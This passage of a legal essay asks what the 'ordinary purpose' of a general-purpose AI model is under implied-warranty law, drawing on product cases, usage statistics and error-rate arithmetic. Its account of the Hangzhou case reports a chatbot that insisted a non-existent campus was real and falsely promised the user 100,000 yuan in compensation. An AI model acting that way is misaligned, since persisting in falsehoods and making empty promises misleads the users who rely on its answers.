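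- EU Directive 2019/770 requires digital content and digital services to be fit for the purposes for which people would normally use content or services of the same type. Any existing law and technical standards are relevant where they apply, and industry codes of conduct can be relevant where there are no such standards. A companion directive, 2019/771, has a similar rule for goods.

The EU wording omits "all", so a trader could try to revive the argument that one normal purpose is enough. This is unlikely to succeed, because the wording uses the plural "purposes" and the directive aims to protect consumers. The EU wording also refers to how people normally use a product rather than why traders supply it, so it can include uses that customers developed themselves. For example, if most owners of cordless drills also use them to stir paint, that may be a normal use, but it is harder to argue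 that shops supply drills for that purpose.

Ireland kept a definition like the British one of 1973, including the phrase "the purpose or purposes", as legalguide.ie's *Common Law Position and Reform* shows. The Supreme Court of Ireland's *James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2014) concerned crushed rock that a quarry had supplied for a youth centre in Dublin. Such rock was originally specified for roads, but builders also used it under floors because it was strong and stable. The rock supplied for the centre contained an unstable form of the mineral pyrite, which made it swell, crack the walls and lift the floors. The rock had cost about €25,000, and the direct cost of the repairs was €1.55 million.

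According to A&L Goodbody's *Pyrite case referred to CJEU*, the court set aside a finding that the seller of the rock had breached the condition that goods be fit for the buyer's particular purpose. The seller probably knew one of the purposes of the order, but that condition arises only if the buyer makes the purpose known. The court upheld the finding that the rock was not of merchantable quality, although it referred questions of EU law to the Court of Justice before finally deciding the appeal. A building company that orders a standard material for a standard use may not think to state the use, so the condition about particular purposes may not be enough to protect it.

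### The marketed use

On June 9, 1986, Nancy Denny was driving a Ford Bronco II when a deer walked into her path. She braked hard and the vehicle rolled over, severely injuring her. She and her spouse sued Ford for negligence, strict products liability and breach of the implied warranty of merchantability. Judge Titone wrote the majority opinion in *Denny v. Ford Motor Co.* (1995) for the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court.

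The Bronco II was a small utility vehicle with a high centre of gravity, a narrow track between its wheels and a short wheelbase. The Dennys presented evidence that these features made it much more likely to roll over than an ordinary car. Ford replied that the features were necessary for driving over rough ground, and that it had designed the Bronco II as an off-road vehicle and not to be sold as a conventional passenger car. A Ford engineer testified that he would not recommend it to anyone who mainly wanted a passenger car.

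In its marketing manual, Ford predicted that many buyers would choose the Bronco II because utility vehicles were fashionable in some suburbs, and it advised that sales presentations take into account how well the vehicle suited commuting and city driving. Ford also suggested that four-wheel drive would appeal to women worried about driving in snow with their children. The Dennys bought the vehicle because they thought four-wheel drive would be safer, and they had no interest in driving off-road.

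The trial judge gave the jury separate instructions on two of the claims. For strict products liability, the jury had to weigh the product's risks against its usefulness and cost, and compare it with alternative designs. For the implied warranty, it had to decide whether the vehicle was reasonably fit for its ordinary purpose. The jury found that the Bronco II was not "defective" under the strict liability test, but that Ford had breached the warranty and that the breach had caused Denny's injuries. The award was $1.2 million after apportionment. Ford argued that the two findings contradicted each other, and a federal appeals court referred the underlying questions of New York law to the state's highest court.

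Titone held that such a verdict was possible because the two claims use different ideas of a defect. The strict liability claim depends on the risk-utility test. Under New York law, the factors in that test include:

- how useful the product is to the public and to the individual user;
- how likely it is to cause injury;
- whether a safer design is available, and whether it would still work at a reasonable price;
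- how aware of the danger the injured user could have been;
- whether the manufacturer can spread the cost of making the product safer.

Under the implied warranty, the jury considers only whether the product was minimally safe for its expected purpose, not whether a better design was feasible or whether the manufacturer acted reasonably. Titone explained this by the two claims' origins in contract law, which deals with a purchaser's disappointed expectations, and tort law, which deals with social policy and the allocation of risk.

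Suppose, with invented figures, that the Bronco's tall, narrow build was worth $60 million to people who drove it off-road and caused $40 million of rollover injuries on paved roads. Suppose also that no other design would have kept its off-road abilities. The design passes the risk-utility test because its benefits exceed its costs. But the $60 million is irrelevant to the warranty claim of a family that bought the Bronco for commuting, which depends on whether the vehicle was stable enough for ordinary roads.

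The warranty standard is stricter because it ignores these benefits, but it still demands little. Titone cited authority that the warranty guarantees a minimal level of quality, not that the goods will meet a buyer's every expectation. The Dennys could not have won merely by showing that a saloon car was more stable.

Marketing was important in *Denny* as evidence of the vehicle's ordinary purpose, and a manufacturer that has recommended a use will find it very hard to argue that the use was not ordinary. But marketing was not the only possible evidence. Titone's general test refers to customary, usual and reasonably foreseeable uses, and a 2004 decision on the New York State Courts website applied the same words. A common use can therefore be ordinary even if the manufacturer leaves it out of its marketing.

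Judge Calabresi (1998), in *Castro v. QVC Network*, applied the same reasoning to a roasting pan. The shopping channel QVC wanted a large pan for a Thanksgiving promotion, but the manufacturer, T-Fal, had none big enough for a turkey. Its French parent company supplied a general-purpose cooking dish without handles, and T-Fal had two small handles added. QVC advertised the pan as suitable for a 25-pound turkey, and also showed it cooking casseroles, cutlets and cookies. Loyda Castro used it for a 20-pound turkey, but the handles were so small that she could grip them with only two fingers of each hand. As she took the pan out of the oven, the turkey tipped towards her and hot fat spilled, causing second- and third-degree burns to her foot and ankle.

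The trial judge instructed the jury only on strict liability, because he thought a separate warranty instruction would repeat it, and the jury found for the defendants. The federal appeals court ordered a new trial on the warranty claim. A jury could have decided that the pan's usefulness for lighter foods outweighed the danger of roasting heavy ones, and still have found it unsafe for the turkey it was sold to roast. Under what Calabresi called the "dual purpose" requirement, the two claims need separate instructions when the evidence shows that a product had more than one purpose.

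The defendants argued that the pan's only purpose was to be a cooking vessel. Calabresi replied that Ford could equally have argued that the Bronco's only purpose was driving. This seems right, because if a court describes purpose broadly enough, every product has only one, and success at the easy uses can hide failure at a hard one. The pails in *Aswan* raised the same problem, but in *Castro* the advertising gave the court a reason to choose the narrower description.

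Castro may not have needed an implied warranty, because advertising the pan as suitable for a 25-pound turkey could amount to an express one. The marketed-use rule adds more in a case like *Denny*, where the seller encouraged a use without making any definite promise about safety.

### The objection to *Denny*

Judge Simons dissented in the New York Court of Appeals' *Denny v. Ford Motor Co.*, arguing that both claims should use the risk-utility test when someone has been injured. He first argued that the strict liability instruction covered every intended or reasonably foreseeable use, including ordinary ones. If the vehicle was not defective for any of those uses, he reasoned, it could not have been defective for an ordinary one.

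This argument works only if "defective" has the same meaning in both claims. A product can pass the risk-utility test because its benefits in one use outweigh its dangers in another, so a jury can find it acceptable overall without finding it safe in each use.

His objections to relying on consumers' expectations are stronger. It is unclear whether the test should use the actual buyer's expectations or an ordinary consumer's. Using the actual buyer's could make manufacturers insurers against any disappointment. If the test uses an ordinary consumer's, jurors may have no idea how safe a complicated modern product could be unless they hear about the cost and practicality of alternatives. The results can also be perverse. A manufacturer might escape liability for a danger it could have removed cheaply, because the danger was obvious and consumers expected it, but be liable for a hidden danger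 in a product that was as safe as current technology allowed. Some products, such as knives, cannot be useful without being dangerous.

The majority answered that the warranty comes from a statute and that the court had no authority to merge it with tort law. Titone noted that most courts that had merged the two relied on state product liability statutes, such as those in Connecticut, Kansas and Washington, and that New York had no such statute. This reasoning explains why the court kept the warranty separate, but it doesn't make expectations easier to identify. Titone mentioned a partial solution from the academic literature, which is to count only expectations that people clearly and widely associate with the normal use of the product.

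Simons objected to the expectation standard in injury cases but accepted it for commercial sales. His objection is therefore much weaker when a buyer complains only that the product she paid for did not do its ordinary job. But his criticisms of the jury's task still matter whenever the product is complicated and buyers disagree about what to expect.

### One pan under three rules

The three approaches differ most when the seller says nothing about a use. Suppose a pan like Castro's is excellent for cookies and casseroles but unsafe with a heavy turkey, and people commonly roast turkeys in such pans. The table gives the likely result under each rule, leaving aside any express promise or particular purpose.

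| Rule | Seller recommends it for a 25-pound turkey | Seller calls it a roasting pan and does not mention turkeys | Seller labels it "for food under 10 pounds only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One normal use is enough | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| All common uses count | Breach | Probably a breach | Probably no breach |
| The marketed use counts | Breach | Uncertain; the buyer must show that roasting turkeys is a customary or foreseeable use | Probably no breach |

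## What the ordinary purpose of a general-purpose model could be

Whether a rule counts one use, all common uses or the marketed use, someone has to be able to list what the product is for. That is easy for a roasting pan. For a general-purpose model the list itself is in dispute, and there are at least four candidates for its ordinary purpose:

- (a) the uses that most people in fact make of it;
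- (b) the uses that its provider advertises;
- (c) the function common to all its uses, which is to follow instructions in language and give usable answers;
- (d) nothing, so that a user could rely only on express promises and on particular purposes that the provider had reason to know about.

Even before ChatGPT, researchers had trouble saying what it means for an AI product to work. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argued that debates about the ethics of AI usually assumed the products worked, although many did not. One example is a Michigan system that falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. The paper considered several definitions of "working" and found each incomplete. Fitness for the intended use is not enough, because some intended uses are impossible, such as telling from a face whether someone is a criminal. A product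 can meet its vendor's claims without solving the buyer's problem. Meeting everyone's expectations is too broad a test, because it includes ethical complaints unrelated to performance. Raji and colleagues instead sorted 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 by type of failure: impossible tasks, faulty engineering, problems after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims.

Everyone knew what the Michigan system was supposed to do. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that when a developer trains a system for one task, testers know what to measure and which inputs to try, and others can repeat the result. A general-purpose model learns mainly by predicting missing words, which is not the task people buy it for. Testers therefore measure broad abilities such as reasoning, and the results are often a poor guide to how well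 the model will do a real job. Further training or a different prompt can also change its performance on what looks like the same task.

Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should generally make rules for uses and their consequences rather than for models. A court hearing a warranty claim cannot fully follow this advice, because the warranty attaches to the product the seller supplied. But the court can assess the product's fitness for each use separately, and to do so it needs a way to decide which uses count.

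### The uses people make of it

Section 2-314 of the UCC refers to the ordinary purposes for which goods "are used", and what people use a product for is a question of fact. Usage studies now show in some detail what people use AI assistants for. If actual use determines ordinary purpose, a model must be fit for whatever people commonly ask it to do, even if its provider would have preferred other uses.

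OpenAI regularly publishes data on how people use ChatGPT. The latest release, dated October 26, 2026, covers a million messages a month from adults between July 2024 and September 2026. A language model labels each message without any person reading it, and OpenAI groups the labels into seven topics. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and health questions, made up 28.1% of messages in September 2026. Writing made up 21.4%, images and other media 8.8%, and help with programming, mathematics and data analysis 4.6%. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) puts looking things up at about one message in five. The rest is self-expression, such as chatting and role play, or fits no category.

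These shares change quickly. In July 2024, writing was the largest topic at 34.1%, and technical help made up 13.5%. Work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2% over the same period.

The shares also depend on whom the sample includes. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and the company's coding agent, Codex, and acknowledges that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025, which covered a million conversations with Claude, put coding at 36%. The two companies classify use differently, but differences in method cannot fully explain a gap this large. Coding could therefore be an ordinary purpose of Claude but a marginal one of ChatGPT, unless a court treats all assistants as goods of one kind. The statute's phrase "such goods" favours that approach, since it refers to a type of product rather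 than a brand.

Health is the most important use to classify correctly, but OpenAI's published topics group it with fitness, beauty and self-care in one label under practical guidance. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* gives a clearer picture. It analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026 that 65,689 American adults had agreed to share. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of them, more than any of the other 27 subjects. On a broader count that includes emotional support, the figure was 22%. People who volunteer their conversations may differ from other users, but surveys also find that this use is common. In KFF's *Poll* (2026), 32% of American adults had turned to chatbots for health information in the past year. Some people also use chatbots to make their own diagnoses, according to *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*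 (Yam, 2026).

The Code does not set a percentage above which a use becomes ordinary. It makes more sense to count the people who ever use the product in a given way than to count messages, because a use can be ordinary even if each person rarely needs it. Most people roast a turkey only once or twice a year, and a driver may need to brake as hard as possible only once in the life of a car. Health is plainly an ordinary use when people are counted, because 49% of those in the Rutgers study had at least one conversation in which it was a main or secondary subject. Rarer uses are harder to classify. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, so a use shared by only 1% of them still involves over ten million people. A court might reasonably count such a use as ordinary if the provider knew about it, and providers do know, because they collect the data.

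A single user also has many purposes. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of new accounts and found that after six months users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. A truck seller can direct commuters to another vehicle, but a model provider cannot separate letter writers from people with health questions, because the two groups are largely the same people.

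Some common uses go against the provider's advice. Makers of cotton buds warn people not to put them in their ears, and many people buy them to do that. Such a warning should carry some weight, because a buyer who has read it can hardly claim that the maker led her to expect safety in that use. But it carries less weight if the product itself encourages the use. Unlike a cotton bud, an assistant can discourage a use, for example by declining to diagnose a rash or telling the user to see a doctor. If it gives a confident diagnosis instead, a general warning elsewhere does little to stop diagnosis from being an ordinary use. The warning may still work as a disclaimer, which is a separate matter from whether the use is ordinary.

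Usage data can also include requests that no product could satisfy. If millions of people ask an assistant which shares will rise next week, answer (a) seems to require the assistant to know. Raji and colleagues described this problem of impossible tasks, and it is probably the best objection to relying on use alone. A defender of (a) can reply that fitness depends on what users can reasonably expect. They cannot reasonably expect a correct forecast, but they can expect the assistant not to present a guess as knowledge. A model that explains why it cannot predict share prices is fit for the question, just as a pharmacist can be competent even though some illnesses have no cure.

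### The uses its provider advertises

Answer (b) makes the provider's responsibility depend more on its own choices. A provider knows its model better than its customers do, and they buy partly because of how it presents the model. It is fair to hold the provider to the uses it promoted, but not to uses that customers invented. Answer (b) would also let a provider limit its exposure by advertising only what its model does well.

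Providers promote some of the same uses that they restrict. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies did not permit tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Less than three months later, the company launched ChatGPT Health, which combines a user's health information with the assistant. Fleming (2026) reports in *ChatGPT introduces new experience that focuses on health and wellness* that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. In April, OpenAI's head of business finance publicised figures on healthcare messages from Americans who live at least 30 minutes' drive from a hospital, and noted that seven in ten messages came outside clinic hours (Willison, 2026). Publicising these figures presents the use of ChatGPT where doctors are scarce as a benefit, even though it does not amount to recommending ChatGPT instead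 of a doctor. OpenAI would find it hard to argue afterwards that such use was not ordinary.

The September 2025 version of Anthropic's policy was narrower. It required businesses that used Claude to give consumers advice in fields such as medicine or law to have a qualified professional review the advice first. Because this rule restricts businesses rather than a person who asks Claude about her own knee, it is weak evidence that her use is abnormal.

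A provider's description of its product can also differ from how most customers use it. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) presents ChatGPT as moving beyond answers and into action. It notes that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something at work as elsewhere. Outside work, however, asking for information is still the largest category, and most messages have nothing to do with work. Even at work, the most common American use is making decisions, at 21.6% of requests, according to Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026).

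The main difficulty with (b) is that advertising for a general-purpose product tends to be too broad or too sparse to define its purpose. ChatGPT's text box has invited people to "Ask anything", which, taken literally, makes every possible request an advertised use. If a court dismisses the phrase as a slogan, there may be little other advertising to rely on, and a cautious provider could avoid responsibility for health questions by never mentioning them, even if half its users asked them. But a court can look beyond advertisements to the whole presentation of the product, including the example prompts on its home screen, the specialised versions the provider sells, and what the assistant offers to do next. If an assistant ends an answer about a headache by offering to interpret a blood test, that offer promotes the use more effectively than a poster would.

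Lawsuits over advertised AI features have so far focused on the advertising itself. In June 2024 Apple showed a more personal version of its Siri assistant, which it then advertised for the iPhone 16, released that September. In March 2025 Apple announced a delay, and within two weeks buyers filed a proposed class action in a federal court in San Jose, alleging false advertising and unfair competition. Those claims depend on what Apple told buyers. For an implied warranty claim, buyers would have to show that the phone was unfit for its ordinary purposes without the feature, which would be difficult because it still made calls, took photographs and ran apps. The claim would be easier to prove if a heavily advertised feature counted as an ordinary purpose in its own right, as answer (b) would allow. But, as with the roasting pan, the buyer might then have an express warranty anyway.

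Answer (b) therefore works best as an addition to (a). Advertising can make a use ordinary before many people have adopted it, such as in the first week after a provider launches a tax assistant. A lack of advertising is a much less convincing reason to ignore a use that everyone knows about.

### The function common to all its uses

Users who want a letter drafted, a tax rule explained or a program fixed all describe what they want in ordinary language and hope to receive something they can use. Because all buyers share this purpose, it is a better candidate for the purpose of the product than a list of uses that changes every year. The ordinary purpose of a general-purpose model would therefore be to follow instructions and give usable answers. OpenAI (2026) similarly describes ChatGPT as functioning increasingly as "a general-purpose assistant".

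This answer covers faults that matter whatever the user is doing. An assistant is defective if it ignores half of an instruction, forgets the beginning of a conversation, replies in a language the user cannot read, or stops in the middle of a sentence. A court could recognise these faults without knowing anything about medicine or tax law, and without deciding whether the request was a common one. The answer also still applies when use changes. When people moved from writing to practical guidance between 2024 and 2026, they continued to expect the same things of the assistant at this general level.

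Judge Calabresi's reply about the roasting pan applies here, because "giving usable answers" is about as broad a purpose as "being a cooking vessel". The research that Wang and colleagues describe strengthens the objection, since a model's general abilities are a poor guide to its performance on a particular task. A model could follow instructions very well on average and still give dangerous answers about drug doses.

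The best reply is to interpret "usable" separately for each kind of request. An invented village is fine in a poem but makes a train timetable unusable. A dose is usable only if a parent can safely give it. Under (c), good letters then no longer make up for bad doses.

That reading has its own problem, because it seems to make the provider guarantee competence at everything. Suppose a user asks for a translation into a language with 300 speakers, and the model has seen almost no text in it. The provider never advertised this use, and few people would attempt it. However, an answer can be usable without being complete. If the model replies that it cannot translate the language reliably, the user has lost a minute and can look for a human translator. If it produces fluent nonsense, she may print it on a sign. The common function therefore requires much less than universal competence, as long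 as an admission of ignorance counts as an acceptable answer to an obscure request. It should not be acceptable for every request. An assistant that referred every question about headaches to a doctor would be useless for a purpose that its users regard as normal. Usage data are still needed to decide which requests the model may decline in this way.

### No ordinary purpose

Answer (d) accepts the difficulty and draws the opposite conclusion, that a general-purpose model has no ordinary purpose. Fortnow and Kim observe that programs such as ChatGPT are not designed for a specific task or industry. Wang and colleagues find that general-purpose systems lack a shared purpose, and that what their applications have in common tends to be technical, such as the size of the model. If fitness means fitness for some purpose, and the product has none, the implied warranty sets no standard for it. On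 this view, a buyer who needs competence in a particular field should get a promise of it or buy a product made for that field.

This would spare judges from inventing performance standards for hundreds of activities and let providers estimate their liability from their own promises. It also suits large customers, because a bank that wants a model to summarise loan files can test several, negotiate a written standard and pay for it.

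The answer is much less attractive for an individual subscriber. Few people would accept that a pocket knife has no ordinary purpose because it has eight blades, or that its maker has weaker obligations for each blade than the maker of a single-bladed knife. If adding features did reduce a provider's obligations, a company selling a tax chatbot could end its duty to give customers passable answers about tax by letting the chatbot write poems as well.

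A defender of (d) might point to two other protections for subscribers, but both are limited. Goods must still pass without objection in the trade, so a model that produced gibberish would fail even without an ordinary purpose, but this test doesn't cover a weakness that all models share. The protection for particular purposes fits badly with automated sales, because a subscriber usually pays before she types a question, when the provider doesn't know that she will later ask about her child's fever.

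Wang and colleagues also make a narrower claim than (d) needs. They show that no single task unites the uses of a general model, and that rules written for all those uses at once tend to be shallow. The individual uses could still be purposes, and the paper recommends paying closer attention to them.

### Computers, phones and consoles

The law was dealing with general-purpose machines before general-purpose models existed. Wang and colleagues note a general reluctance to hold the makers of such machines liable for what customers do with them. Telephone companies are not held liable for crimes organised by phone, nor computer makers for harms planned on laptops. This helps a provider defend itself when a customer uses its model to write a fraudulent letter. It is less relevant to a warranty claim, where the user complains that the product worked badly. A telephone maker may owe nothing to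 the victim of a kidnapping arranged by phone but still have to refund a customer whose phone garbles every tenth word.

Buyers of early business computers often relied on the tasks they had discussed with the seller. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a New Jersey company bought a computer system to handle six bookkeeping functions, but only payroll worked properly. The buyer won on express warranty and on fitness for its particular purpose. The case is consistent with answer (d), but there a salesman had studied the buyer's business and recommended a system, whereas a person who subscribes to an assistant on her phone has not discussed her needs with a seller.

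For simpler devices, courts have chosen a common function as the ordinary purpose. In *Birdsong v. Apple* (2009), two buyers argued that the iPod was unfit because it could play music loudly enough to damage their hearing. A federal appeals court treated listening to music as the ordinary purpose and rejected the claim, since the buyers had not alleged that their iPods failed to do anything they were designed to do. The court did not need to ask what people mainly listened to, and the purpose it chose was still specific enough to identify a failure, such as an iPod that could not play music.

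Early versions of the PlayStation 3 let owners install another operating system, such as Linux, until Sony removed the feature through an update in 2010. Owners who refused the update lost access to Sony's online network. Under (a), the console probably remained fit, because nearly everyone had bought it to play games and watch films. Under (b), the owners had a better case, because Sony had promoted the feature. An appeals court revived some of their class action's claims about what Sony had told buyers, and the case later settled. The episode is also relevant to hosted models, which a provider can change overnight without asking anyone to install anything.

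A model used as an assistant differs from all these machines because it is both the platform and the program. The maker of a computer supplies the platform, and other companies supply most of the programs that do particular jobs. If a tax program miscalculates, the buyer complains about the program and can reasonably expect the computer only to run it correctly. An assistant takes the request and works out the tax itself, so if its purpose is only to respond to instructions, nobody is responsible for the fitness of the result. The computer is a closer comparison when a deployer buys access to a model and builds a tax service on it. The deployer then resembles the maker of the tax program, and a general standard for the underlying model is easier to defend.

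### An example with 1,000 conversations

Suppose a provider advertises an assistant only for writing and code, and the assistant handles 1,000 conversations in a month. The figures in the table are invented. A failure is a conversation that ends without a usable answer, and the last column gives the highest failure rate that a court would tolerate. These limits are assumptions, because how to set them is a separate problem.

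| Use | Conversations | Failure rate | Failures | Assumed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 400 | 2% | 8 | 5% |
| Facts | 300 | 4% | 12 | 5% |
| Code | 200 | 10% | 20 | 15% |
| Health | 100 | 12% | 12 | 3% |
| All conversations | 1,000 | 5.2% | 52 | 6% |

The assistant stays within the limit for every use except health, where it fails four times as often as the court would tolerate. The four answers give these verdicts if the provider has made no express promise and knows of no particular purpose:

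| Ordinary purpose | What the court examines | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Actual uses | All four uses, if 10% of conversations is enough to count | Breach, because of health |
| (b) Advertised uses | Writing and code | No breach |
| (c) Common function, averaged | All conversations together | No breach |
| (c) Common function, by kind of request | Each use separately | Breach, because of health |
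| (d) None | Nothing | No breach |

Two of these verdicts could easily change. If a use had to make up 15% of conversations to count, health would not count and the provider would win under (a). The provider would lose under (b) if it had run even one advertisement for health questions. The verdict under (a) also assumes that the assistant must suit all its common uses, whereas under the old English rule its performance on writing alone would have been enough.

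The averaged version of (c) has a different problem. The overall failure rate is the sum of each use's share multiplied by its failure rate, so it depends on what customers use the model for as well as on the model itself. Suppose that the next month people ask for 200 pieces of writing and have 300 conversations about health, while the other figures stay the same. The assistant now fails 4 times in writing, 12 in facts, 20 in code and 36 in health, for a total of 72. The overall rate rises to 7.2% and the provider is in breach, although the model is as good as it was before. If the provider then attracts another 1,000 conversations about writing, with 20 more failures, the overall rate falls to 4.6%, which is within the limit, although the assistant still fails in 12% of its conversations about health.

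## How reliable a model must be

No statute sets a limit on failure rates like the 3% for health answers or 5% for letters in the example above, and courts seldom state one either. Courts start from the rule that merchantability is a minimum, and they have worked out through disputes over cars, music players and fish soup how low that minimum is.

### A minimum level of quality

The Suzuki Samurai was a light sport utility vehicle, tall and narrow like the Bronco II in *Denny*. Two owners sued Suzuki on behalf of about 45,000 Californian buyers, alleging that the design made the vehicle dangerously likely to roll over. They did not allege any injury or damage, and one of them had driven hers 90,000 miles before selling it. They wanted Suzuki to pay the cost of correcting the design.

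Justice Nott (1995), in *American Suzuki Motor Corp. v. Superior Court*, held that owners of Suzuki Samurais that had never rolled over had no implied warranty claim. The warranty provides for "a minimum level of quality", and the vast majority of Samurais had met that standard by providing ordinary transport. The opinion relied on an earlier case about Firestone tyres. The federal judge in that case reasoned that tyres which lasted their full lives without failing had been fit for their purpose, even if they shared the alleged defect. The court recommended addressing the safety problem by petitioning the federal road safety agency for a recall. The agency had denied two such petitions in 1988, noting that the Samurai's rollover record appeared to be within the range of most similar vehicles.

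Mercedes-Benz later relied on the wording in *American Suzuki* to argue that a defect breaches the warranty of merchantability only if it stops the car providing transportation. Marisa Isip had paid nearly $47,000 for a new Mercedes whose air-conditioning stank, whose transmission hesitated and lurched, and whose exhaust gave off white smoke. Six repair visits in the first year did not fix it. Mercedes asked for the jury to be instructed on its narrower test, but the trial judge told the jury that a car should be "in safe condition and substantially free of defects", and the jury awarded her $20,000. Justice Kriegler (2007) upheld the award in *Isip v. Mercedes-Benz USA, LLC*. As in *Rogers v. Parish*, a car must do more than provide transportation, and the narrower wording in *American Suzuki* came from a dispute about cars that mostly had not failed.

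Marcusen (2008), in *CA's Flavor of Implied Warranty Leaves a Sour Taste*, criticised a recent California appellate decision, apparently this one, for expanding a warranty that courts had treated for decades as a baseline assurance. The objection is weaker than it looks because the jury measured Isip's loss by the difference between the car's value as warranted and its value as delivered, so a trivial defect would have led to a very small award.

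In *Joseph Birdsong v. Apple, Inc*, the iPod buyers lost because they could point only to a risk. Their players could reach 115 decibels, but Judge Thompson (2009) observed that this only gave users the option of listening in a risky way. A seller breaches the warranty if the product lacks "even the most basic degree of fitness for ordinary use". Thompson contrasted *Hicks v. Kaufman & Broad* (2001), in which homeowners could sue over foundations that had not yet cracked, because expert testimony suggested that they most likely would. Buyers can therefore sue before a product fails if the failure is nearly certain, but not if it is merely possible.

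A product can even injure someone in ordinary use and still be merchantable. In 1959 Priscilla Webster ordered fish chowder in a Boston restaurant, and a bone lodged in her throat. Doctors removed it two days later. A jury sided with her, but the highest court in Massachusetts ruled for the restaurant. In *Webster v. Blue Ship Tea Room, Inc*, Justice Reardon (1964) reasoned that diners should expect an occasional bone in chowder but need not expect tainted fish. He reviewed several old recipes and found no sign that their writers had worried about bones.

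An assistant may therefore make some mistakes and still be fit, but answering every question does not make it fit, just as being able to move did not make Isip's car fit. Many users know that assistants make mistakes, as diners know that fish can contain bones. But a diner can often feel a bone before swallowing it, whereas a wrong dose in an answer looks the same as a right one.

### One wrong answer and a defective model

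If a bottle of lemonade bursts in a customer's hand, the bottler cannot defend itself by showing that the other million bottles were sound, because each bottle is a separate purchase and must itself be merchantable. If each answer from a model were judged separately in the same way, a single answer giving the wrong drug dose would breach the warranty of merchantability, however rare such errors were.

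A monthly subscriber, however, buys the use of one model that gives her all her answers, so one wrong answer is only weak evidence about the product she bought. A deployer that pays for each request has a better argument that it buys answers one at a time. That argument may still fail, because Webster's bowl of chowder was also a single sale, and it was merchantable with a bone in it. A court would do better to consider how often the model fails at that kind of request and how much harm the failures do.

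Even at a low error rate, most regular users will get some wrong answers. If a model errs with probability *p* on each answer, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* answers is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At an error rate of 2%, a user who gets 50 answers has a 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

| Error rate per answer | At least one error in 10 answers | In 50 answers | In 200 answers |
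|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

For 95% of users to get 50 answers without an error, the error rate would have to be about 0.1%, one-twentieth of 2%. A provider whose model errs 2% of the time can hardly call an error a remote possibility, as Suzuki could with rollovers. For a regular user, an error is closer to the cracked foundations in *Hicks*. But the certainty of some error does not prove a breach, because the errors may be harmless. A 2% rate of bad suggestions that would be excellent for birthday messages would be alarming for children's medicines.

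Real errors are not independent. A model that has learned a dosing rule wrongly will tend to get it wrong whenever it comes up, so some users see the same error repeatedly while others see none. A 2% error rate still averages one error per 50 answers, but fewer users encounter an error than the table shows.

A user's experience is also a poor measure of the error rate. Fifty correct answers in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an error rate of nearly 6%. The parent who received a wrong dose could learn more by putting the same question to the same version of the model 100 times, each time in a new conversation. If 60 of the answers are wrong, the model has a serious fault on that question. If only one is wrong, she was unlucky and would need to show that even a 1% error rate is too high for a child's medicine, though she might well succeed. The provider of a hosted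 model may have changed the version since, so the evidence can be lost unless someone has kept it.

### The Hangzhou decision

A Chinese court has ruled on a claim against the provider of a general-purpose chatbot that gave false information. In 2025 a man asked the chatbot about university admissions, and it described a campus that did not exist. He objected, but it insisted that the campus was real. When he produced evidence, it said it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if its information was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, claiming 9,999 yuan from the provider for the misleading information and the broken promise.

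The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, this was China's first case on a provider's liability for hallucinations. The judgment is unpublished, and the firm's account relies on a notice that the court posted on WeChat on December 29, 2025. Other accounts differ in details. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the dismissal to January 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the December notice that the judgment had already taken effect.

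The court first rejected the user's claim to the promised money. An AI system is not a legal person in China, so it could not make a binding promise itself, and the provider had not used it to communicate an offer of compensation. The court added that the user could not reasonably rely on such a statement because the output of these systems is so uncertain.

For the invented campus, the court treated the chatbot as a service, so the user had to prove that the provider was at fault. It set three duties:

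- The provider must review toxic, harmful and illegal content strictly. It has no equivalent duty to guarantee accuracy, because users can ask about anything and checking every answer was beyond what was technically feasible.
- The provider must tell users conspicuously that the content is AI-generated and may be wrong, with further warnings for professional questions that affect personal safety or property.
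- The provider must take the technical measures that are standard in the industry, so that the service's reliability reaches the average market level. Services that extend into healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship must do more.

The provider had met all three. It displayed notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface, completed the required security filings and assessments, and showed that it had several layers of safeguards. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* adds that the user had shown no actual harm, since the false information had not affected his later decisions.

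This was a tort case about fault, and an American warranty claim would not depend on how careful the provider had been. However, the "average market level" resembles the American requirement that goods be generally acceptable in the trade. In either system, filings and safeguards would be weak evidence that a model meets such a standard, because they show only the provider's effort. A provider can take every usual measure and still have a chatbot that is wrong much more often than its competitors.

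It is also unclear when a general-purpose assistant "extends" into healthcare. The court described this chatbot as mainly a tool for creating content and finding information, but users often ask such tools about their health. If the stricter duty applies only to products sold as medical, it misses most medical questions. If it depends on the question being asked, one assistant must meet two standards in the same conversation. The second reading is more demanding, but it requires extra care where errors are more dangerous. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University quoted by Sixth Tone, similarly recommends that courts consider the content's potential impact on users' rights.

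### What the tests measure

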